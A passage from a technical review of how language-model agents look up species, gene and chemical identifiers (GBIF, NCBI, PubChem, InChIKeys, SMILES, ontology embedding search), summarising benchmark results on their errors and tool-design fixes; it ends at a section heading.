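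The overall figure weights all models equally, including small ones and some from 2023, so it overstates the problem for the best models. It also counts "limited" as an error, although that is a weaker claim than a detailed description of the microbe. But GPT-5 nano's low rate may partly reflect caution, since it answered "NA" about twice as often as most other models when Münch and colleagues asked about real species.

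A database lookup provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. A search for *Solispira lumina* should find no record, and the system can then tell the user that it couldn't verify the name. But the tool must also check the taxonomic rank of any match, because if GBIF doesn't have a species, it may return a higher group, such as the genus. For the invented species *Mycobacterium ferrum*, it could return the identifier of the real genus *Mycobacterium*, and a tool that didn't check the rank would assign that identifier to the species.

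An empty result doesn't prove that a name is invented. *Prochilodus Cearensis* failed because of a capital letter, and Apidae because it had too many matches. GBIF also lacks some real names, such as *Cercopis spumaria*, an old name for the meadow spittlebug that Teich and colleagues found in a German text from 1858. A tool should report why it found nothing, so that the agent can correct the spelling, add a kingdom or ask the user instead of retrying with a name from memory.

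An empty result is also weaker evidence that a name is made up when the database is small. Before MetaboT looks up a plant in Wikidata, its PlantDatabaseChecker tool searches for the name in a local file of the plants that MetaboT's knowledge graph covers. This filter is sensible because the graph holds data from only 1,600 plant extracts and can't be used to answer questions about other plants. But a failed match shows only that the file doesn't contain that spelling, and nearly all real plant names would fail.

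PlantDatabaseChecker also requires an exact match, so it can reject plants that the graph does contain. The misspelling "Tabernaemontana cofeoides", with one *f*, would fail, as would an outdated synonym, or a genus name if the file lists only species. GBIF uses stricter matching for names in curated checklists because it assumes someone has already checked them, but names that users type haven't been checked. MetaboT could avoid many false rejections by finding the accepted name first and then searching the file for it. If it finds no match, it should tell the user that the plant isn't in this dataset, rather than that the plant doesn't exist.

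### Letting a model fill the gaps

When a lookup fails, a system can ask a language model to suggest another name. Teich and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of this approach. They extracted animal names from descriptions of the kingdom of Württemberg published between 1824 and 1886. Many had old spellings, such as "Thurmfalke" for the modern "Turmfalke" (kestrel). The software first searched a local copy of GBIF data. If it found nothing, a model used the name and the surrounding text to suggest a modern scientific name, which the software then looked up.

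An expert checked 300 cases and could settle all but 27. The last column of the table, derived from the other two, shows how often the model was right when the database had no match.

| Method | Names given an identifier | Correct identifiers | Correct where the lookup had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup only | 60.9% | 92.0% | none given |
| Lookup, then Gemma 2 | 100% | 77.0% | about 54% |
| Lookup, then GPT-4o | 100% | 80.7% | about 63% |
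| Lookup, then Llama 3.1 | 100% | 83.0% | about 69% |

The models always suggested something, so the system never returned an empty result. Between a third and a half of their suggestions were wrong. The final identifier still came from GBIF, so these errors were mostly real identifiers assigned to the wrong organism, which are harder to spot than a blank. For example, the system linked the bean goose to the greylag goose.

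Most errors were close to the right answer. With Llama 3.1, the genus was correct in 89 percent of cases and the order, a much broader group, in 98 percent. When only the model's suggestion supports the species, a system could return the identifier of the genus instead. Teich and colleagues published their dataset with both sets of results, so users who need precision can keep only the direct matches. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may suggest better names.

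### Agents that query gene databases

*GeneGPT* (2023) was an early system that taught a language model to query the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). Its prompt contained instructions for NCBI's API and a few worked examples. When the model wrote a web address followed by an arrow, software fetched the address and added the reply to the prompt. According to *Beyond GeneGPT* (2025), finding the official symbol for a gene alias takes two of these calls, one to search the gene database and one to fetch the record.

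Abedini, Shami and Silvello (2026), in *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning*, rebuilt two versions of GeneGPT with a newer model, GPT-4o mini, and tested them on GeneTuring, a genetics benchmark with 50 questions per task. The two versions converted 98 and 92 percent of identifiers from Ensembl, a genome database, to the correct gene symbols, but scored only 0.68 and 0.76 on aliases. Ambiguity could explain the gap, because an Ensembl identifier belongs to one gene, whereas an alias may be obscure or shared. Abedini and colleagues didn't break down the errors by task, but they found three causes across all tasks: answers missing from NCBI, calls in the wrong format, and replies so long that the model lost track of the question.

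Their own system, GenomAgent, queries several databases in parallel and combines the answers. It scored 0.98 on the two naming tasks together, compared with 0.92 for the best original version of GeneGPT. Over all nine tasks it scored 0.93 against 0.83, and the whole test cost $2.11 instead of $10.06. The comparison doesn't show which change helped, because the older scores came from a model that OpenAI withdrew in 2023 and, as Abedini and colleagues acknowledge, they didn't test the parts of their design separately.

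Access to a database doesn't guarantee a correct lookup. In *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested ten setups on a larger version of the same benchmark. GPT-4o got 99 percent of the Ensembl conversions wrong from memory but 99 percent right with web access. None of the other setups had high accuracy on this task, although three of them could query NCBI. Two of those three were versions of GeneGPT, which did very well on the same task in Abedini and colleagues' tests. The studies don't explain the difference, but it suggests that results depend heavily on how the model does the lookup.

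One way to reduce this dependence is to have the model write less of the database call. *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* (2025) reports that smaller models in GeneGPT wrote incorrect web addresses or failed to read the returned records. MetaboT avoids the first problem because its tools build the query.

Models can also make mistakes when copying the result. Soares and colleagues found that ChatGPT became unreliable when they gave it more than five species at once. Even though it could query GBIF, it wrote GBIF addresses that didn't exist and attached real ones to the wrong names. They got much better results with at most three names at a time. They also had ChatGPT write a Python program, and the program could handle longer lists but had trouble with typing errors. A combined system could use the model to correct the names and ordinary code to copy the identifiers.

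### Outages and discontinued services

A live lookup fails when a service it depends on is unavailable. Soares and colleagues lost their connection to GBIF in March 2024, when OpenAI replaced the plugins that ChatGPT had used to reach it. They tried to repeat the experiment a year later with three versions of ChatGPT, but all three replied that they couldn't call the API.

Databases can also shut down. iDigBio, which runs a US portal for museum specimens, no longer updates its data and expects to keep its API running only through 2026. It directs visitors to a GBIF portal for current records and to iChatBio, a conversational agent that searches iDigBio, GBIF and a library of biodiversity literature.

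A local copy protects against outages. GBIF publishes its matching service as a package that anyone can run on their own computer, with a date in each version's name. Users have to replace the copy regularly to keep it current. Tools that rely on a live service should report a failed connection separately from an empty result. Otherwise, an agent could mistake a server outage for evidence that a species doesn't exist.

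## Converting chemical names and SMILES strings

Software can calculate a molecule's InChIKey from its structure, whereas a species' Wikidata number has to be looked up. A chemistry system therefore has less to look up if it starts with the right structure. Most questions give a name instead, and the best way to convert it to a structure depends on the kind of name.

### Three routes between names and structures

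Common names such as "aspirin" and "quinine" don't describe the molecule's structure, so a program has to look them up. It sends the name to PubChem and receives a record with a SMILES string, an InChIKey and a PubChem number. A match shows that PubChem links the name to that structure, but the user may have meant another form of the substance. A newly designed molecule may have no record.

Systematic names follow the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), so a program can parse them. In 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid, the systematic name of aspirin, "benzoic acid" specifies a ring with an acid group, "acetyloxy" a second group, and "2" the position where that group attaches. OPSIN, an open-source program, applies these rules without consulting a database, so it also works for molecules that nobody has made. *NISPO* (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026) cites OPSIN's original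 test, in which it converted about 99 percent of the names and 99.8 percent of the structures it returned were correct. But OPSIN can't detect a mistake in the name itself. If a model writes 3-acetyloxybenzoic acid for aspirin, OPSIN returns the structure of that other molecule.

Other conversions need only the structure. RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit, reads a SMILES string and calculates the formula or a standard version of the string. The InChI software calculates an InChI, a text description of the structure, and condenses it into the shorter InChIKey. The same version of the software always gives the same result for the same structure.

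| Route | Example | What a result establishes | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database lookup (PubChem) | "aspirin" to SMILES | The database links this name to this structure | Whether the user meant this form |
| Parsing (OPSIN) | "2-acetyloxybenzoic acid" to SMILES | The naming rules give this structure | Whether the name was right, and whether any database has the molecule |
| Computation (RDKit, InChI) | SMILES to InChIKey | The key belongs to this structure | Whether the structure was right, and whether any database has the molecule |

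Writing a systematic name for a structure is harder than reading one, and for years most programs that could do it were commercial. Runcie and colleagues had a coding agent write an open-source one, NISPO. They counted a name as correct if OPSIN converted it back to the original structure. NISPO passed this test for 98.1 percent of 103 million PubChem molecules, compared with 99.0 percent for PubChem's own names, which come from a commercial program. The test excluded salts and molecules with more than 50 non-hydrogen atoms.

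Chemists wouldn't necessarily use a name that OPSIN accepts. For one molecule, NISPO generated "alpha-oxotryptamin", which OPSIN accepts even though it lacks the standard final "e". Such names are fine for moving a structure between programs, but a database search for them could easily fail.

### From an indole string to its InChIKey

MetaboT's SMILESResolver tool takes a SMILES string and returns an InChIKey. Bekbergenova and colleagues illustrate it with `C1=CC=C2C(=C1)C=CN2`, which is indole, a compound of two fused rings. A program reads the string from left to right:

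1. `C1=CC=C2` is a chain of four carbons, with double bonds between the first and second and between the third and fourth. The digits mark two places where rings will close.
2. `C(=C1)` adds a fifth carbon and, in a side branch, a sixth. The second "1" joins the sixth carbon to the first, which completes a ring of six.
3. `C=CN2` continues from the fifth carbon through two more carbons to a nitrogen. The second "2" joins the nitrogen to the fourth carbon, which completes a ring of five.

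The string contains no hydrogens. The program adds seven, enough to give each carbon four bonds and the nitrogen three, so the formula is C8H7N.

RDKit then puts the atoms in an order that doesn't depend on how the user wrote them, and produces the canonical form `c1ccc2[nH]ccc2c1`. The lower-case letters mark aromatic atoms, which share electrons around a ring, so the double bonds have no fixed position. `[nH]` records the hydrogen on the nitrogen. RDKit converts every valid SMILES string for indole to this same form, but other programs have their own canonical forms, which is one reason databases can list different strings for aspirin.

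The InChIKey avoids this problem because one standard defines it for everyone. Indole's is SIKJAQJRHWYJAI-UHFFFAOYSA-N:

| Part of the key | Meaning |
|---|---|
| SIKJAQJRHWYJAI | The formula, the connections between atoms and the positions of the hydrogens |
| UHFFFAOY | The arrangement in space and any unusual isotopes (this value means that the structure specifies neither) |
| S | Standard settings |
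| A | Version 1 of InChI |
| N | No protons added or removed |

Aspirin's key ends in the same letters, UHFFFAOYSA-N, because its structure specifies no arrangement in space or isotopes either. The first two parts are hashes, made by scrambling the description into a fixed number of letters. Similar molecules get unrelated letters, and no program can work backwards from a key to a structure without a table of known molecules. A language model can't realistically do this calculation without running a program, so an InChIKey is as opaque to it as a PubChem number.

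SMILESResolver gets the key from the web service of GNPS, a platform for mass spectrometry data. Since the key depends only on the structure, MetaboT could calculate it locally with RDKit and avoid the service's outages. A successful calculation doesn't mean that MetaboT's knowledge graph contains the molecule.

### Valid strings for the wrong molecule

Swapping the last two atoms of the indole string gives `C1=CC=C2C(=C1)C=NC2`. RDKit accepts it and InChI produces a key, but the molecule is isoindole, which has the nitrogen in a different position. Its formula is still C8H7N, so comparing formulas would also miss the error.

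Language models often write a valid SMILES string for the wrong molecule. In *ChemToolAgent*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to convert 50 systematic names to SMILES. GPT-4o wrote a valid string for 66 percent of the names but the correct molecule for none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a valid string for 70 percent and the correct molecule for 10 percent.

One way to prevent malformed strings is to use SELFIES, a notation Li and colleagues describe in which every string corresponds to a chemically valid molecule. They point out that this doesn't guarantee the molecule is a good one for the task. With SELFIES, GPT-4o's malformed answers would have described valid molecules, probably the wrong ones, without producing an error message.

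Names can go wrong in the same way. In an example from *SciReasoner* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a chemistry model all failed to name a molecule from its SMILES string. Their names looked plausible, but the errors included missing halogen atoms, chains of the wrong length and a reversed three-dimensional arrangement. Converting the names back to structures with OPSIN and comparing them with the original would catch these errors. When the user supplies only a name and the model writes the SMILES string, there is no original structure to compare, but a database lookup can provide an independent one.

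### Salts, tautomers and missing stereochemistry

A string can also describe the right substance in the wrong form. Salts are a common example, since manufacturers sell many drugs as salts. SMILES separates the parts of a salt with a dot, so the sodium salt of aspirin is `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)[O-].[Na+]`. The InChIKey covers both parts, so the sodium changes the first block. The aspirin ion alone keeps aspirin's first block, BSYNRYMUTXBXSQ. Only the last letter of the key changes, from N to M, because the ion has lost a proton. A search for aspirin's first block would find the ion but not the salt.

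Software can remove the sodium before it calculates the key. This makes sense for a question about what aspirin treats, but not for one about the salt's weight. A public lookup tool has to handle such cases, but *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* excluded them from its benchmark, ChemIDBench, by discarding SMILES strings with a dot and names that contain words such as "hydrochloride". These and other filters cut 3,025 approved drugs to 1,553.

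Tautomers are forms of a molecule that convert into each other when a hydrogen moves and the double bonds shift. The hydrogen is on an oxygen in 2-hydroxypyridine and on a nitrogen in 2-pyridone. RDKit's canonical SMILES strings for the two differ, but their standard InChIKeys are the same because standard InChI treats this hydrogen as mobile. Some tautomers, such as acetone, `CC(=O)C`, and its enol form, `CC(=C)O`, have different keys, so a search by key for one would miss the other.

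Stereochemistry is the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space. Many molecules have mirror-image forms with identical connections, which SMILES distinguishes with the symbols `@` and `@@`. A string without them is still valid. The amino acid alanine shows the effect on the key:

| Form | SMILES | InChIKey |
|---|---|---|
| L-alanine, found in proteins | `C[C@@H](C(=O)O)N` | QNAYBMKLOCPYGJ-REOHCLBHSA-N |
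| D-alanine, its mirror image | `C[C@H](C(=O)O)N` | QNAYBMKLOCPYGJ-UWTATZPHSA-N |
| Alanine, form not specified | `CC(C(=O)O)N` | QNAYBMKLOCPYGJ-UHFFFAOYSA-N |

A user who pastes the last string and searches by the full key won't find L-alanine. A search by the first block finds all three but doesn't distinguish between them.

How strict the comparison should be depends on the data. Mass spectrometry, for instance, usually can't distinguish mirror images. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for chemistry agents, compares only the first block when an agent works out a structure from a spectrum. Runcie and colleagues include the stereochemistry in their round trip, so NISPO's test would reject an answer with the wrong mirror image that *Crucible* would accept.

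MetaboT's graph stores both a full InChIKey and an InChIKey2D, a key for the flat structure without stereochemistry. Bekbergenova and colleagues saw models confuse the two. The flat key is usually just the first block of the full key. If a query compares a 27-character key with stored 14-character keys, nothing matches, and the empty result looks like missing data. Checking the key's length would reveal the mistake. Software can shorten a full key by cutting it at the first hyphen, but recovering a full key from a short one requires a lookup, which may return several candidates.

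### Conversion without tools

Models newer than GPT-4o still make many mistakes when they convert from memory. *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 9,201 molecules. GPT-5 converted systematic names to SMILES correctly 43.7 percent of the time and SMILES to names 43.5 percent of the time. But when it rewrote a SMILES string as an explicit list of atoms and bonds, it was right 92.3 percent of the time. It could evidently read most of the strings, and its main difficulty was writing a name or a SMILES string.

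Common names give similar results. In *ChemInsight*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model gave the right systematic name for between 44.5 and 78.8 percent of common names and the right SMILES string for between 29.4 and 56.6 percent. These figures come from only 50 questions, some of which tested other skills. Hu and colleagues note that people with search engines or chemistry software can answer such questions almost perfectly, because the answers are in databases.

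Scores vary widely between tests. In *SpecMol* (2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash named at most 6 percent of structures correctly, while GPT-5 achieved 43.5 percent elsewhere. *SpecMol* converted each name back to a structure and compared InChIKeys, so strict scoring of names doesn't explain the gap, but differences in the molecules, prompts or model settings might. *Chem-R* (2025), by contrast, required an exact match, which penalises correct alternative names. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1 percent there from SMILES to name and 33 percent from name to SMILES.

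Specialised neural networks don't solve the problem either. STOUT, which translates between SMILES and names, scored 55 and 70 percent on the two tasks in *Chem-R*. In *SpecMol*, 30 percent of the names it gave to structures led back to the right InChIKey. Like a language model, STOUT predicts a likely answer, whereas OPSIN and NISPO apply explicit rules.

### ChemToolAgent and the limits of tools

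ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent, gave GPT-4 access to 18 tools. Its developers assessed it on only 14 tasks, so Yu and colleagues built a larger version, ChemToolAgent, with 29 tools and tested it more widely. After each tool call, the model decides what to do next. The tests included specialised tasks with 50 questions each and exam questions from three existing benchmarks.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
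|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMILES to systematic name | 0% | 70% | 2% | 70% |
| Systematic name to SMILES | 0% | 64% | 10% | 68% |
| SMILES to formula | 8% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| High-school and college exams | 80.5% | 71.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| College calculations | 60.7% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Graduate exams | 40.5% | 33.8% | 52.3% | 45.9% |

The formula scores reached 100 percent because RDKit calculates a formula from the structure. The tools for systematic names could search two databases, PubChem and ChemSpace, or use STOUT, a neural network, so a result could be a recorded name or a prediction. A tool that returns both should label each result as recorded or predicted, so that the agent can account for the difference in reliability.

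ChemCrow scored only 2 percent on converting SMILES strings to names with either model, because it had no tool for that conversion. The big improvement therefore came from having the right tool rather than from the loop itself.

On the exams, tools lowered the score in five of the six comparisons. ChemCrow did worse than the model alone in all six. Yu and colleagues then showed the agent five worked examples before the high-school and college questions. With Claude, it now scored 82.9 percent, compared with 78.6 percent for Claude alone with five examples. With GPT-4o, it improved to 75.7 percent but still trailed the model alone, at 79.0 percent. Some of the loss therefore came from how the agents used the tools.

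A chemist helped classify the errors of the GPT-4o version. Of 102 errors on the specialised tasks, more than 99 percent came from the tools, mostly neural networks that predicted a reaction or property incorrectly. Of 64 errors on the high-school and college questions, more than 90 percent were mistakes in reasoning. In one, the agent correctly looked up the SMILES strings of two solvents and counted their hydrogens, but made an algebra mistake and gave their ratio as 1:9 instead of 1:6.

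Sometimes the agent called a suitable tool but gave it bad input. When asked about a drug combination's side effects, the agent put "SMILES:" in front of the SMILES string, and two tools rejected the input as invalid. The agent then described the compound to another language model and relied on its general remarks, which led to a wrong answer. The tools could have prevented this by removing the prefix or returning a clearer error message than "Invalid SMILES".

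Yu and colleagues hypothesize that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracts a model from the question, and that some outputs conflict with what it learned in training. They did not test this.

### Chemistry agents in 2026

Two years later, access to tools still doesn't guarantee a correct conversion. In *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared newer models on name conversion, first in a general tool-using loop and then in agents designed for chemistry.

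| Model | General loop | Chemistry agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88.2% | 92.2% (ChemCrow) |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.9% | 78.8% (S1-NexusAgent) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.6% | 53.2% (ChemCrow) |

All these systems had tools, so the scores don't measure how much the tools added. They do show that the agent's design affects performance, and that the same design can help one model and hinder another.

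In the *Crucible* benchmark of 1,078 research tasks and 75 specialised tools, Liu and colleagues found that stronger models benefited more from access to the tools. The best of the 14 models tested scored only 0.545 out of 1. Agents often submitted chemically invalid results after their tools had run without an error. For example, an energy calculation can run normally and return a plausible number for the wrong electronic state, much as InChI returns a valid key for the wrong molecule.

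Tools can also make results worse, as access to a chemistry simulator did in some cases in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test built around that simulator. Without the simulator, however, models scored between 27 and 42 percent, while always choosing the most common answer would have scored 31.5 percent. Asking them to reason step by step changed their scores by only about 8 points in either direction, so it was no substitute for the calculation.

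### When a lookup returns the wrong molecule

Name conversion matters even when the user doesn't ask for an identifier, because what a model can recall about a molecule depends on how the question refers to it. *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* tested seven models on what 896 approved drugs treat. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, a model specialised in chemistry, was right for 38.8 percent of the drugs when given the common name and 2.1 percent when given the SMILES string. The other six scored between 22.5 and 43.5 percent with the name and at most 3.7 percent with the string.

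The models could answer other questions from the SMILES strings. ChemDFM-v2.0 correctly determined whether a drug contains a benzene ring 94.6 percent of the time from its string and 76.7 percent of the time from its name. Recognising a drug from its string did not help the model much with questions about the drug's uses. It wrote the correct name for 62 of the strings, but when asked about those drugs' uses, it was right for 40.3 percent of them when given the name and only 3.2 percent when given the string.

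Giving the models both the SMILES string and the name recovered 91.8 to 99.4 percent of the gap in the six models tested this way. ChemDFM-v2.0, for example, rose from 2.1 to 36.3 percent. A second experiment looked up the names in a database and covered more kinds of fact, such as the protein a drug acts on. The lookup recovered 83.6 to 98.8 percent of the gap. Without it, the models could name only 0.1 to 12.0 percent of the molecules from SMILES.

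Even with the lookup, the models answered only 14 to 27 percent of those questions correctly, because a name can't help a model recall a fact it never learned. A system that has already found the drug's record should therefore take the fact from that record where possible. Training can partly replace the name lookup, but the method in *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* trains a separate add-on for each molecule, which would be impractical for a large database.

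The benefit depends on getting the right name. When the researchers paired one drug's SMILES string with another drug's name and asked for the molecule's identity, six models repeated the mismatched name 60 to 87 percent of the time and gave the name matching the string at most 1 percent of the time. They also described the named drug's use almost as often as when they saw its name alone. But when asked about a benzene ring, they mostly followed the string. A model could thus give one drug's use and another drug's structure for what it treats as a single molecule.

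Asking the model to check whether a name matches a molecule is unreliable. Five models rejected only 17.5 to 43.1 percent of wrong names taken from a structurally similar drug. ChemDFM-v1.5 had the highest rate, but it also rejected about a third of the correct names, so it was hardly better than the others at telling right names from wrong ones. ChemDFM-v2.0 accepted 93.6 percent of correct names. It rejected 84.3 percent of wrong names when the two molecules differed greatly in size, but only 36.9 percent when they were similar. All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the leading models may detect more mismatches.

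A faulty lookup is likely to return a similar molecule, such as another drug in the same family. If the tool returns that drug's name, the model will probably describe that drug's real use. A user could find this error harder to spot than a failed lookup, since every statement might be true of a real drug.

Software can do the comparison far more reliably than a model. If the user supplied a SMILES string, the tool can calculate its InChIKey and compare it with the key in the retrieved record. If only the first blocks match, the structures differ in stereochemistry, isotopes or protons. If the first blocks differ, the record may describe another molecule, a salt or a tautomer that InChI doesn't merge, so the tool should report the mismatch before the model uses the name. ChemIDBench used this method to check PubChem's results against the structures in ChEMBL. If the user gives only a name,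 the tool has no structure to compare, but it can show which form it found, such as "aspirin, sodium salt", and let the user correct it.

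## Matching chemical classes and ontology terms against local files

Flavonoids, a large family of plant compounds, are a chemical class, so they have no single structure from which software could calculate an identifier. A system must find the class in a vocabulary, and users often don't know the official label. They may write "flavonoid pigments" for "Flavonoids", just as a doctor may write "pale fundi" for HPO's "Depigmented fundus" (the fundus is the inner back surface of the eye). The second example comes from *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations* (Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025). Fuzzy matching can correct a misspelling, but it can't connect "pale" with "depigmented". Embedding search often can, because it compares meanings.

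These vocabularies are also small enough to store locally. *OntologyAligner* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) indexed 19,836 HPO concepts under 44,814 labels and synonyms. At 3,072 four-byte numbers per label, the index takes up about 550 megabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory.

### Finding the nearest entry

Embedding search has four steps:

1. An embedding model converts every label and synonym in the file to a vector (a list of numbers), and the program stores each vector beside its identifier. This happens once.
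2. The same model converts the user's phrase to a vector.
3. The program calculates the cosine similarity between the phrase's vector and each stored vector.
4. It returns the identifier of the entry with the highest similarity.

For a query vector *q* and a stored vector *v*, the cosine similarity is:

$$\cos(q, v) = \frac{q_1v_1 + q_2v_2 + \dots + q_nv_n}{\sqrt{q_1^2 + \dots + q_n^2}\;\sqrt{v_1^2 + \dots + v_n^2}}$$

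The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A concept with several labels gets the score of its best-matching label.

The table shows an example with invented vectors of three numbers each. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands.

| Stored label | Vector | Similarity to "flavonoid pigments" (0.8, 0.6, 0) | Similarity to "nylon" (0.6, 0, −0.8) |
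|---|---|---|---|
| Flavonoids | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Isoflavonoids | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.86 | −0.02 |
| Steroids | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.17 | −0.77 |

All these vectors have length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1. For "flavonoid pigments" and "Flavonoids", the top is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. This is the highest score, so the program returns the identifier of "Flavonoids".

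The entry whose embedding is nearest to a term's is often the wrong one. *Biomedical Text Normalization through Generative Modeling* reports that embedding models matched synonyms to the right entry in SNOMED CT, the large clinical vocabulary, 65 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the model. Longer vectors didn't always help, since a model with 1,024 numbers per vector slightly outperformed one with 1,536.

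### MetaboT's chemical-class tool

MetaboT's ChemicalResolver tool uses embedding search to find classes in NPClassifier, a scheme that sorts natural products (compounds made by living things) into several hundred classes. Bekbergenova and colleagues exported the classes from MetaboT's knowledge graph to a local file, converted them to vectors with an OpenAI embedding model, and stored the vectors in FAISS, a library for fast similarity search. When a question mentions a class, an agent extracts the name and passes it to the tool, which returns the IRI and type of the matching class. In one published session, a user asked MetaboT to rank plant extracts by their number of aspidosperma alkaloids, then repeated the request for tetraketide meroterpenoids.

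Because the file is exported from the graph, the tool can only return identifiers that the graph contained at export. This rules out nonexistent identifiers as long as the graph keeps its old ones. Someone must rebuild the file whenever the graph gains a class.

Bekbergenova and colleagues tested MetaboT's complete queries but not this tool separately, so the tool's accuracy is unknown. They also don't describe a minimum similarity below which it returns nothing.

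### When the right entry is missing

Nylon is synthetic, so a classification of natural products has no class for it. In the invented example, its nearest entry is "Flavonoids", with a similarity of 0.36. A program that always returns the nearest entry would give nylon the identifier for flavonoids, and an existence check would not catch the error because the identifier is real. A similarity threshold of 0.7 would prevent this error and still accept "flavonoid pigments".

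Real scores don't separate right from wrong so neatly. Hier and colleagues list cases in which the nearest HPO entry was wrong and a better one scored slightly lower:

| Phrase | Nearest entry | Similarity | Better entry | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand weakness | Shoulder weakness | 0.97 | Hand muscle weakness | 0.96 |
| Bilateral foot drop | Bilateral clubfoot | 0.94 | Foot drop | 0.93 |
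| Pale fundi | Pale eyelashes | 0.92 | Depigmented fundus | 0.91 |

A threshold of 0.95 would accept "Shoulder weakness" for hand weakness but reject "Depigmented fundus" for pale fundi. These scores come from BioBERT, an older embedding model for medical text, and other models may give very different ones. A designer therefore has to set the threshold separately for each model, using test phrases that include some with known matches and some with no correct entry.

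How a system handles matches below the threshold also matters. Eryılmaz, Arzideh and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models*, used a threshold of 0.9 to correct medical codes in German hospital letters. If no entry reached it, their system kept the language model's original code. This avoids replacing a correct code with a poor match, but it lets through codes that nobody has looked up. Leaving the code blank would be safer if a person can fill it in later.

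A system can also show a language model several candidates and let it reject them all. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026) told 33 models to return an empty answer if no search result was good enough. An empty answer counted as an error if the search had found a relevant code. In *Improving Automated Deep Phenotyping Through Large Language Models Using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Garcia, Westerfield and colleagues (2024) instead required the model to choose from the list so that it wouldn't invent identifiers. They acknowledge that this can produce nonsensical choices when the search finds nothing relevant.

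### Broader terms, similar terms and other vocabularies

Most wrong matches are close to the right term. Garcia and colleagues' system, RAG-HPO, assigned 1,624 HPO terms to published case reports, and 256 of those terms didn't match the ones human annotators chose. Of these 256, 163 were related to the correct term, 86 were unrelated and only 7 had identifiers that didn't exist. In one case, the system matched "healed tongue lacerations" to glossitis, inflammation of the tongue, although HPO has a term for lacerations inside the mouth.

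Choosing a broader or narrower term changes the results of a database query, though it may be harmless in a patient summary. For example, flavonols are one kind of flavonoid, so a query that uses the flavonol identifier for a question about flavonoids would miss all the other kinds. Using the flavonoid identifier for a question about flavonols would return too many compounds. NPClassifier has three levels (pathway, superclass and class), so a tool should also report the level of its match.

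Song and colleagues added a step that tells a language model how similar candidate terms are related in HPO's hierarchy. For the phrase "homocysteine that were persistently elevated", the model first chose the broad term for abnormal homocysteine levels. Given the hierarchy, it chose the narrower term for high levels. The step fixed some errors but raised overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

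Different vocabularies can also cover the same concept. ChEBI and ClassyFire, another chemical classification, each have their own classes and identifiers for flavonoids, and these won't work in a query that expects NPClassifier. Keeping each vocabulary in a separate index prevents these mix-ups. Without an index, models can confuse vocabularies even when the prompt names the right one. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, asked GPT-5.2 for SNOMED CT identifiers. For MCV, a measurement of red blood cells, it sometimes gave 787-2, a correct code from LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests.

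Local files also become outdated. Like ChEBI, HPO keeps the old identifiers of merged terms, and Song and colleagues accepted those as correct. More than half of their 13,390 test phrases had at least two acceptable identifiers. A system that stores identifiers should replace old ones with current ones, or two records of the same symptom may not match.

### SPIRES separates the phrase from its identifier

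Caufield, Hegde and colleagues (2024), in *Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)*, used a language model to extract phrases from a text and other software to find their identifiers. Their method is part of a free package called OntoGPT. The user first writes a schema, which lists the fields to fill in and the vocabularies allowed for each. For a recipe, the prompt might ask for a food item and an amount. From "garlic powder (2 tablespoons)", the model extracts "garlic powder" and "2 tablespoons". A separate program, the annotator, then searches a food vocabulary for "garlic powder" and finds FOODON:03301844. The software then checks that the identifier's prefix belongs to an allowed vocabulary.

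Caufield and colleagues tested 100 random terms from each of three vocabularies. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, SPIRES found the correct identifier for 98 terms from the Gene Ontology, all 100 from a mouse anatomy vocabulary and 97 from MONDO, a disease vocabulary. Without SPIRES, the same model got 3 Gene Ontology terms right and at most one MONDO term. For mouse anatomy, it repeatedly gave identifiers from a human anatomy vocabulary. GPT-4 Turbo usually refused to give identifiers without SPIRES.

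The test used official labels, so the annotator could find them without interpreting unfamiliar wording. These scores therefore don't measure how well SPIRES handles the phrases that doctors or chemists write.

The annotator's result also depends on the phrase it receives. SPIRES with GPT-4 Turbo found only 18 of the 100 MONDO identifiers, partly because the model changed some names. For example, it shortened "UV-induced skin damage, susceptibility to" to "skin damage". In another test, the model was given a title about ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, but extracted "Lisinopril", one drug in that class. An annotator can then find the correct identifier for Lisinopril even though the title doesn't mention it.

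Later systems also kept extraction separate from matching. *Automatic genetic phenotype normalization from dysmorphology physical examinations* (Weissenbacher, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to assign HPO terms to doctors' notes. All the competing systems extracted phrases first and then matched them to HPO, and three of the five used a language model for the extraction. Manda describes a related system, DRAGON-AI, which retrieves existing ontology entries to help a language model draft new ones for experts to review. Many newer systems also use a language model to choose among the entries that the search finds.

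### How much retrieval helps with HPO terms

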